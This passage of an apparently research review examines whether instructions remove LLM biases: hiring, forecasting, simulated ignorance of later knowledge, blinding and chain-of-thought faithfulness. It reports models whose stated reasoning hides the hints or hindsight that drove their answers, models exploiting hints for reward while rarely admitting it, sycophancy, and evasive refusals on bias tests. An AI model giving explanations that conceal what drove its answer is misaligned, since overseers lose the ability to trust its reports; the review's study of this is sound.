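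Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which suggests that the models were not just following that language. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer largely removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates.

Every prompt contained an instruction, so these results show only the bias that remained. The models may have leaned towards Black candidates even without the instructions, as Claude 2.0 did, or the instructions may have caused the lean.

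Blinding a model to race is also hard because details other than names can signal it. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni group, the models still favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The gap reached 13.1 points with Mistral.

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model's internal activations. Using a separate set of prompts, they found the direction in which activations differ between Black and white people, then fixed each activation at the midpoint along it. They did the same for gender. Unlike an instruction, this edit has a definite size, and it brought the average gaps below 2.5 points, but it could also change overall acceptance rates substantially. For Gemma-3 12B with the Meta details, average acceptance rose from 48% for white candidates and 59% for Black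 candidates to 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but raising white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would have brought acceptance only to 59%.

### Equal treatment, reversal and evasion

A gap of zero can come from fair decisions or from a refusal to decide. Suppose a model would invite 60% of applicants to interview if their résumés gave no sign of race:

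| Result of the instruction | White applicants invited | Black applicants invited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Reversal | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Evasion ("I can't decide") | 20% | 20% | 0 |

To distinguish equal treatment from evasion, a researcher needs the acceptance rate when race isn't mentioned and the number of refusals, as well as the gap in acceptance rates between races. Equal rates can also hide opposite errors in individual pairs, because those errors cancel out in the average.

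Evasion is especially easy to miss on BBQ, a widely used test of stereotyping. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on Uber, and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that we can't tell, so a model that always says "can't tell" gets full marks on ambiguous questions like this one. BBQ also has versions that supply the missing fact, where that answer is wrong. On the ambiguous questions, Ganguli and colleagues' instruction cut their largest model's bias score by 43%, or by 84% with reasoning. Accuracy stayed high when the fact was supplied, so a general shift towards answering "can't tell" doesn't explain the improvement.

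Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to three later models on the ambiguous questions. Their accuracy and bias figures imply these shares of wrong answers:

| Model | Stereotyped: before | Stereotyped: after | Against the stereotype: before | Against the stereotype: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
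| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 24.1% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 13.7% | 9.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

Both kinds of wrong answer became rarer, but stereotyped errors still outnumbered the others. This is undercorrection, with no sign of reversal. The law-school result therefore doesn't mean instructions against demographic bias generally overshoot.

Self-critique can look even more successful. In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer BBQ questions, then told it to "remove bias from your answer" by answering again. The bias score fell from 0.136 to 0.023. The second pass changed 19.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.5% from right to wrong. But the score subtracts answers that go against a stereotype from answers that follow it, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

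Other scores can't detect overshooting. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four kinds of training, and prompting had the better average on all six models that received both. Its score on BBQ is the share of answers that don't follow the stereotype, so a model gets full marks for always refusing or for always choosing against the stereotype. The prompts offered only the two people as options, so choosing at random would score about 50%, and six of the seven models started between 44% and 54%. A simple warning about the type of bias raised GPT-4o-mini from 46.9% to 56.5%, while a request to reason about avoiding bias raised it to 92.5%. GPT-4o-mini gave fewer stereotyped answers, but the score can't show whether it treated the groups equally.

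Correction requests can also make answers worse. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a generic request for self-correction lowered the average scores of four small models by 6.5 to 13.5 points over eight tests. On maths word problems, Llama-3.1-8B lost 14.6 points, while the others lost between 0.3 and 2.8. Many of the biggest losses were on the fairness tests. Qwen3-8B fell from 72.4% to 20.6% on one of them, although two models improved on another. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues forced models to begin with a stereotyped thought and then applied several correction methods. The models often refused to answer or rewrote their answers incoherently. The same behaviour may explain some of the losses on the fairness tests.

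### When a reversal is an overcorrection

Some reversals might reflect a defensible policy. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether equal treatment or a preference for Black students is better, but they suggest that a preference may be desirable where a decision is meant to address past injustice and local law allows it. Tamkin and colleagues also do not try to settle the debate over affirmative action, and describe their prompts as a dial that companies and governments could set.

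This is a good reason not to call every reversal a bias. A correction can be excessive only by comparison with a target:

excess = gap with the instruction − target gap

A gap of +7 is seven points too high if the target is zero, but three points too low if a university has decided on a preference of 10 points. The researcher needs to set the target before she runs the test, because otherwise she can justify almost any result.

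The professor in the law-school experiment asked for recommendations that didn't depend on race, so +7 in favour of Black applicants is an overcorrection, whatever one thinks of affirmative action.

The reversals are also hard to see as a policy, because a policy would need a reason for the size of the preference. The gap under the plain law-school instruction ranged from −15 to +10 depending on how long feedback training had lasted. In hiring, the gap could depend on whether the prompt included a description of the company. Someone who supports affirmative action has little reason to want a preference that varies with such details.

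Stating the target in the prompt can work. In another of Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, models filled in pronouns in sentences about workers, such as a nurse whose shift was ending. With no instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each occupation. When told to avoid stereotypes and reason first, the largest model brought this correlation close to zero, mainly by using "their". When the prompt gave the percentages to aim for, such as 90% female and 10% male, the correlation was close to 1. Either result could be right in some setting, and the model could produce both. However, the second prompt gave the model the desired answer, which is easier to use than the size of a bias it would have to subtract.

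### Telling a forecaster to be rational

In forecasting, the target is usually less controversial. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a random series of 40 numbers and asked it to forecast the next two. Each number was the previous one multiplied by a constant, ρ, plus a random shock, so the best forecast of the next number is ρ times the latest one. That forecast equals the latest number when ρ is 1 and doesn't depend on it when ρ is 0.

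The model overreacted to new numbers, as people do in the same task. Gao and colleagues measured this by comparing each forecast error with the latest change in the forecast. The coefficient was −0.456, where zero would mean no overreaction. When the model raised a forecast by 10 points, the outcome tended to fall about 4.6 points short of the new forecast.

| Prompt or model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
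|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −0.456 | −0.365 | −0.315 | −0.260 |
| "You are a sophisticated rational investor." | −0.472 | −0.391 | −0.311 | −0.255 |
| Warning about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.286 | −0.155 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.073 | −0.068 | −0.003 | −0.027 |

The sentence about a rational investor does not mention the bias, its direction or its size, and it left the overreaction almost unchanged. The longer warning defined extrapolation bias as giving too much weight to recent data and told the model to avoid it. This warning supplied the direction, and the results improved. However, about half of the bias remained when ρ was 0.8, and 96% remained when ρ was 0, where the bias was largest.

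A likely reason is that the right amount of correction depends on ρ, which the model would have to estimate from the series. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in the model's parameters and that prompts can't remove it. Testing a prompt that stated ρ, or explained how to estimate it, would help decide between these explanations, but Gao and colleagues tested only the two prompts in the table.

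They repeated the test with monthly returns on large American stocks. A return one point higher in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. The rational-investor prompt increased this to 0.43, and the warning reduced it to 0.23. Fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 changed it to −0.12, so a higher return in the latest month now lowered the forecast.

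Gao and colleagues describe this as a correction, and the new direction matches what happened in the market. But in the test period, from 2016 to 2024, the figure for actual returns was only −0.048. Although the estimate is imprecise, it suggests the fine-tuned model predicted more than twice as much reversal as occurred. The model may have learned a correction that suited the earlier period but was too large for the later one.

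## Ability: ignoring information the model has read or learned

A forecasting model that keeps extrapolating after a warning may lack information about how much to correct. It may also lack the ability to correct, which is the last of Wilson and Brekke's conditions. An order to ignore one fact is a good test of ability because it specifies exactly what the model should disregard.

The information a model is told to ignore can be in its prompt or its weights. A job candidate's race is usually in the prompt, while the winner of the 2024 US presidential election is in the weights of any large model trained on later text. Telling the model to ignore the information doesn't remove it from either place. The model computes each word of its answer from the whole prompt, so the candidate's race is still part of the computation when the prompt also says "ignore the candidate's race". The weights don't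 change while the model answers, so they still contain the election result after the model is told to forget it. The instruction is another input, which may reduce the information's effect or push the answer in the opposite direction.

Blinding a model to a fact it learned in training is much harder than deleting a line from its prompt, so people who test models as forecasters often instruct them to ignore such facts instead.

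### Forecasting events that have already happened

Testing a forecaster on future events can take years. Testing it on past events is faster, but a model trained after an event may remember the outcome. A common solution is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this simulated ignorance and compare it with true ignorance, where the model's training data ended before the outcome.

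The researchers gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 201 questions resolved before any model's training data ended, and about 276 resolved after every model's training data had ended. (The paper gives the total as 477 in one place and 470 in another.) Each model answered every question under four prompts. Two asked for a direct answer and two for step-by-step reasoning, and one of each pair told the model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Every question resolved after that date.

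Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. All nine models did better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. If the date limit had worked, they would have scored the same on both sets of questions.

The headline result is that the instruction left 52% of the gap in place:

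share remaining = (later score − earlier score, with the date limit) / (later score − earlier score, without it)

The 52% can be roughly reproduced from the published averages. Without the date limit, the models scored about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, a gap of 0.13. (The paper labels the 0.11 as a score with the date limit, but it fits the other figures only as a score without it.) With the date limit and direct answers, the gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models, or about 0.07 overall. The 52% is therefore roughly the second gap divided by the first, the same kind of ratio as E1/E0 in the anchoring tests, and not the share of questions on which the models broke the date limit.

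Unlike the anchoring tests, this comparison uses different questions with and without the cue, so the later questions might be harder. Several results suggest they are not. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, using forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own training cutoff.

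The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because the training text covers them so heavily.

Closing half of the gap doesn't mean the models ignored half of what they knew. A model that remembers that an event happened might forecast 95% without the date limit, for a Brier score of 0.0025. If the instruction only makes it more cautious and it forecasts 70%, its score rises to 0.09. That closes more than a third of the distance to 0.24, although the forecast still depends on the remembered outcome.

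### Reasoning that kept to the date

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the models' step-by-step reasoning for anything that people could have known only after the date limit. It found no violation in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. People who checked a sample of 36 agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time. The explanations alone would have suggested that the instruction worked, but the gap under these prompts was 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others, slightly larger than with direct answers.

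In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It started with an estimate of 10–20%, based on past wars, and then forecast 4%. It may have lowered its estimate because it remembered the outcome, but a forecaster who knew nothing about 2023 could also have chosen 4%. The evidence of leakage comes from scores over hundreds of questions rather than from individual forecasts like this one.

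The paper concludes that reasoning models are worse at simulating ignorance, and suggests that their training teaches them to write compliant explanations for answers they already have. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because a model that remembers more outcomes has more to suppress, and the paper doesn't divide each group's remaining gap by its initial gap.

### Known answers labelled as predictions

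In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model claims to know from what it can answer. They asked models to predict 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, by choosing each value from a short list. Each value appeared in the list twice, once with a statement that the model already knew the outcome and once with a statement that it didn't. A second prompt told the model to assume it was the end of the previous month and answer as it would have then.

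| Model | Claims to know: no date | Claims to know: past date | Correct: no date | Correct: past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

The accuracy figures exclude facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and guessing would score about 27%. With the past date in the prompt, three of the four models almost never claimed to know the facts, but their accuracy didn't change. GPT-5, for example, said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51. Forecasting skill doesn't explain such results, because GPT-5, when given the past date, was right 83% of the time about the period its knowledge covered and 39% of the time about the period after it.

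The date limit in the Metaculus experiment reduced the models' advantage, but the past date in Qian and colleagues' experiment had no effect on accuracy. The form of the answer may explain the difference, because a model can respond to the instruction by hedging when it gives a probability but not when it has to pick one value. The wording also differed, since their prompt asked models to imagine an earlier date and didn't forbid them to use later knowledge.

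Asking a model what it knows doesn't solve the problem either. When the prompt gave no past date, GPT-5 said it didn't know 46% of the facts from the period its knowledge covered, but it answered 75% of those correctly. A researcher who kept only the questions GPT-5 said it couldn't answer would therefore still be testing it mostly on facts it remembered.

### The same statistics in 2008 and 2030

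Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for hindsight without measuring accuracy. They gave three open-weight models the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures and asked for forecasts one year ahead. One prompt gave the real figures and the date May 15, 2005, and included an instruction marked "IMPORTANT!!!" not to use any other knowledge from after May 15, 2002. Another prompt kept the figures and the instruction but changed the date to February 15, 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make much the same forecasts in both cases.

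The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed it for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were greatest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, every model made lower forecasts under the real date than under 2030. The models mostly interpreted the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, but treated inflation as the greater risk under 2030. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date often mentioned no forbidden events and seemed sensible on their own, so only the comparison with 2030 gave reason to doubt them.

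The date might affect a forecast for reasons other than hindsight. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by trying fake dates up to 2035, when the models had no later knowledge to ignore, and most of the differences were much smaller. The models might also have misread the instruction and assumed they could use anything from before the date of the forecast. In a second test, the cutoff was the date of the forecast itself, and the models failed again. That test is harder to interpret, because a model may legitimately know more about the months before November 2008 than about the months before February 2030. But some violations were clear, such as when Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 in a forecast dated August of that year.

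The date alone can bring out this kind of knowledge. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) audited 15 models from seven developers. The models made eight predictions from each of a set of monthly snapshots of US economic data, and Jia measured how much more often they predicted a fall for 11 crisis months than for 36 calm ones. Adding the date to an otherwise undated snapshot increased this difference by 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 38.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase was statistically significant for all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but for none of the three older models with usable results.

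Jia then labelled the data with dates five and a half years off. The same ten models' pessimism followed the false date, so they treated ordinary months labelled 2008 as crisis months. None of these prompts included an instruction to ignore anything, so the audit measures the influence that such an instruction would have to overcome. Jia notes that this influence need not come from remembering the exact outcome, since a general impression of 2008 is enough to make a model pessimistic.

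### Models that never saw the later text

The surest way to keep a fact out of the weights is not to train on it. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on web text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. Instruction-following examples written freely by a modern model could have introduced later facts, so they built these examples from each year's own documents, adding only connectives such as conjunctions and pronouns. As a check, they measured how well each model predicted news headlines from different years. Predictions grew steadily worse for headlines after the model's cutoff, as expected if it had never seen later text.

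To measure the value of hindsight, Yan and colleagues had these models rate 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and compared the ratings with the next day's returns. When each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The difference between the two models' ratings also predicted returns, at 0.264 points per standard deviation. Hindsight is the most likely reason for the 2024 model's advantage, although the later models also do slightly better on general tests and may just be better at reading headlines.

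However, each model has only 1.3 billion parameters. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, they score between 23% and 26%. Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version on their economic facts, and it got 29% right for facts from before its cutoff and 25% for facts from after it. So although this model can't leak later events, it shows almost no knowledge of earlier ones either. Forecasts from a model this small are weak evidence of how a frontier model would have forecast the same events.

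### An irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

Information in the prompt may be easier to ignore, since the model can work from the rest of the text. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that gives some support for this. The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. A problem about the cost of fairground rides might also mention how far a neighbour travels to the bus station.

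OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the 100 original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Putting two instructions at the start of the prompt raised accuracy on those versions to 77.8%, which recovers about a quarter of the loss. The first told the model to solve school maths problems, and the second told it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" in them. The share of problems that the model solved no matter which irrelevant sentence was added rose from 6% to 15%. The first instruction made no significant difference by itself, so the improvement came from the permission to ignore information. The instructions showed little sign of a side effect on two other sets of ordinary problems, where accuracy fell by 1.5 points on one and rose by 1.1 on the other.

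The model could usually ignore the extra sentence, but not reliably. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem without the instruction, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems. Taking the most common answer to each problem gave 88.1% accuracy, a much larger improvement than the instruction produced. The model therefore had the ability that Wilson and Brekke's last condition requires, in the sense that it sometimes produced the right answer. The instruction made it do so only slightly more often.

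Later models had the same weakness when there was more to ignore. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, tested models on problems with different numbers of irrelevant facts. On problems that took five steps, increasing the number of irrelevant facts from one to 15 reduced the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Training on problems with many distractors helped, but the study didn't test an instruction to ignore them. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so the percentages in both studies are probably out of date.

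### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Unlike an arithmetic problem, a decision about a loan or a scholarship often has no correct answer that the model can work out, so a model told to ignore the applicant's race has to estimate what it would have decided without knowing it. Christian and Mazor tested how well models do this. They adapted 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and varied only the person's race and gender, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither and referred to the person as "they". The model's answer to that version is the target for its estimate, and researchers can measure it exactly, which they could never do with a person.

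The table shows the average distance between each model's answer and its target, in log-odds of "yes". A distance of zero would mean the model answered as if it had never seen the person's race and gender.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
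| Answer only from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the target, and the most direct request for the blinded answer moved them furthest. On one scholarship question, GPT-4.1 had favoured men by 0.67. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

The first three instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under all three. This is compatible with the greater distances between the answers and their targets. For example, an instruction that adds two to everyone's log-odds moves every answer away from its target without changing the gap between groups. Something similar happened here, since the instructions often made "yes" more likely overall.

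Christian and Mazor conclude that models can't simulate their own ignorance. The results support that, but they don't show that race and gender were still influencing the answers to the same degree. The target came from a prompt with no instruction, so the distances from it combine any remaining bias with the instruction's effect on scenarios that don't mention race or gender. The last row of the table suggests that this side effect can be large. In that test, Christian and Mazor put a correctly redacted scenario into the conversation and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Neither race nor gender then had a detectable effect on the answers, but the answers were still far from the target. Running the same instructions on the scenarios without race or gender would separate the side effect from the remaining bias.

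A large change in log-odds can also make little practical difference. Moving from 5 to 14 raises the probability of "yes" only from 99.3% to almost 100%.

### Asking a copy that never saw the details

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. The copy doesn't see the earlier conversation. In a successful use, the procedure has four steps:

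1. The model reads the full scenario and an instruction to ignore race and gender.
2. It writes a version without those details and sends it to the copy.
3. The copy answers "yes" or "no".
4. The original model reads that answer and gives its own.

The models often failed at the second step. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned race or gender in what it sent, but it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender in a third of its calls under the "ignore" instruction. Qwen left in such pronouns in 78% of its calls. Sometimes a model left out the question.

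The researchers therefore tested the last step separately, by supplying a correct redaction and the copy's reply themselves. Both models usually accepted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the target than with no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group. This is good evidence that the method works when the redaction is correct, but it doesn't test the whole procedure as a model would carry it out.

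The results for sycophancy were weaker. The models read both sides of 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as roommates arguing about washing up. Asking GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed its bias, from 9.34 in the user's favour to 5.94 against. The blinded copy read the disputes with "my side" and "their side" replaced by labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Seeing the copy's verdict reduced the bias much more than the instructions alone did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

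Christian and Mazor call this difference knowing sycophancy, because the model saw the copy's unbiased answer and overrode it. That term seems too strong. The model could also have overridden the copy because it still judged the user's side more convincing, as it would with an unnoticed bias. In both cases, the model that gives the final answer has seen the information withheld from the copy.

The copy seems to bypass the ability condition more than meet it. The original model is no better at disregarding race than before, but it has a better answer to repeat. Ms. Green could do something similar by sending an anonymous file to another partner and adopting that partner's opinion, although no colleague has exactly her judgment. The applicant's race could still affect follow-up questions that the original model answers itself, such as what interest rate to set after approving a loan on the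 copy's advice.

A model that puts a redacted prompt to a copy of itself doesn't need to know the direction or size of the bias, but it still has to recognise which details to remove and accept an answer that may differ from its own. A researcher who can redact the prompt herself can avoid both problems by using the copy's answer directly, which is ordinary blinding. A copy doesn't help with learned facts because it has the same weights. For example, a fresh copy of GPT-5 can recall Intel's share price as well as the original can.

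### When the remaining facts reveal the cue

Blinding works well in the roommate disputes because judging them doesn't require knowing which person is the user, and because the model reads both accounts. A user who asks for advice about a quarrel normally gives only one side, and changing "I" to "Person D" wouldn't supply the other side.

In other cases, the model can infer the cue from facts it needs for the task. Jia removed the dates from the economic snapshots and asked models to guess the year. For months before 2025, GPT-5.5 was right every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 were right at least 95% of the time. An interest rate near zero and a sudden jump in unemployment identify 2020 almost as clearly as the date does. Deleting those figures would hide the year but also remove information the model needs for its forecast. Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in résumés,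 where membership of an alumni group revealed a candidate's likely race.

It is also easy to remove the wrong information. Jia's full prompts contained details besides the date that could identify the period. For most models these details made no difference once the date was there, but for GPT-5.4-mini they accounted for 57% of the total effect, so deleting only the date would have left more than half of that model's hindsight in place.

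Sometimes the cue is relevant to the task. A doctor needs to know a patient's sex to interpret some blood tests, so hiding it from a model that gives medical advice could make the advice worse. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness can depend on knowing such facts. In these cases the model has to use the information for one purpose and disregard it for another, which blinding doesn't allow.

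Partial blinding can still be worthwhile. GPT-5.5 could work out the year of every earlier snapshot when asked, but stating the date made its predictions 21.5 points more sensitive to whether the month was in a crisis. It evidently used the date less when it had to infer it. Qwen3.6-27B, which identified the year only 9% of the time, reacted almost as strongly as GPT-5.5 when given the date. Asking a model to guess the hidden cue is therefore a useful way to check whether the cue is really hidden, but a correct guess doesn't prove that the model would have used it.

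## When only the stated reasoning changes

A model that can't disregard something may still write as if it had. When forecasting models had to answer as of January 2023, their written reasoning almost always kept to that date, although their scores still reflected later knowledge. An instruction such as "ignore the previous score" is meant to change the answer, but it also describes what a good explanation would look like, so a model can supply that explanation without changing the answer.

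### Four possible outcomes

In the essay example, a stray 9 in the prompt raised the score from 6 to 8. After a warning, the score and the explanation can change together or separately:

| What changes | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Falls to 6 | "I set the earlier score aside", then criticism of the essay's evidence |
| Only the answer | Falls to 6 | The same praise as before |
| Only the explanation | Stays at 8 | "I set the earlier score aside", then the same praise as before |
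| Neither | Stays at 8 | The same praise as before |

The researcher can't tell from the explanation alone which of these happened. She can run matched prompts with and without the stray 9 to see whether the score still depends on it. She can edit the reasoning, or copy it into another prompt, to test whether it affects the score. She can also read the model's internal activations to see whether they still represent the cue, and alter them to test whether that representation affects the score.

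The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks combined several of these methods. Models showed a racial preference between matched résumés despite instructions against bias, and the success of the internal edit is good evidence that race had affected their decisions. When models reasoned before deciding and the preference persisted, they justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so someone reading the reasoning would not have noticed the bias. But models would probably give neutral reasons without the instructions too, so the experiments don't show that the instructions removed signs of bias from the explanations.

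### Using a hint and mentioning it

Most research on this gap uses hints, cues that point to a particular answer. Researchers ask a question with and without the hint, select the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They modified reasoning problems by adding features such as a suggested answer. Models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning never mentioned it.

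Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that reason at length. As Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers the four models that followed the hints most often and the four that followed them least often. The last column is the share of answers that changed multiplied by the share of those changes without an acknowledgement.

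| Model | Changed to the hinted answer | Acknowledged the hint when it did | Changed without acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 16% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% | 11% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% | 10% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 14% |
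| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5% |

(The last column is approximate because the first column includes a sixth kind of hint, reordering the options, that the second column leaves out.) Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged hints much less often than Qwen3.5-27B, but it also followed them half as often. The two models therefore followed hints without acknowledging them about equally often, which is not clear from either rate alone.

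The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. An expert's view and an earlier judgment are typical of the cues that people ask model judges to disregard, which suggests that reading the reasoning is an unreliable way to catch such biases.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When the method first searched for key words such as "professor", the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The reasoning usually mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that it didn't present the opinion as a reason for the answer. For example, a model might write "The professor thinks it's B, but I'll check" and then arrive at B. Differences in method may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints here and only 39% in Anthropic's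 test. Young's hints were more explicit, and one told the model to use the leaked answer, so a model that used it was partly following an instruction. Some of the unacknowledged changes may also be random, because an answer that would have changed without the hint sometimes matches the hinted option by chance.

Users who see only the final response learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) analyzed 10,506 answers that hints had changed. Models mentioned the hint only in their thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in the final response in 0.5%, and in both in about 32%. In the other 11.8%, they didn't mention it at all. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint in their responses. A simpler explanation is that responses to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

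Young didn't tell the models to disclose the hints or to disregard them, so the rates describe what models do by default. A warned model might acknowledge hints more often but still follow them just as often. To find out, a researcher would have to measure both rates with and without the warning.

### What a missing mention can show

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. A hint might lead a model to consider an argument for B that it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then lead it to choose B. The written argument would then be part of the cause even if it never mentioned the hint.

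They tested this by recombining prompts and reasoning. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

effect through the reasoning = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint and the model's original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 25%. Leaving out the hint but substituting the reasoning the model wrote under its influence raises the probability from 10% to 50%. The hint then adds 15 points directly and 40 through the reasoning, so the reasoning does much more than justify an answer the model had already chosen.

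With a professor's opinion as the hint, the effect through the reasoning differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect in some cases and smaller in others. The model that checked the reasoning for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have done so. Zaman and Srivastava reran two other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings of both tests held.

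Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and found that, for Gemma-3-4B, a set of 16 responses that followed the professor had a close to 90% chance of including at least one that mentioned the hint. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The result is therefore compatible with a model that leaves the hint out of 87% of its responses, and a user normally sees only one response.

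If matched cases show that a cue changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the cue, then the explanation left out a cause, and a reader couldn't have used it to detect the bias. The rest of the stated reasoning may still have influenced the answer. Without matched cases, the omission shows very little, because the cue may have had no effect on the answer.

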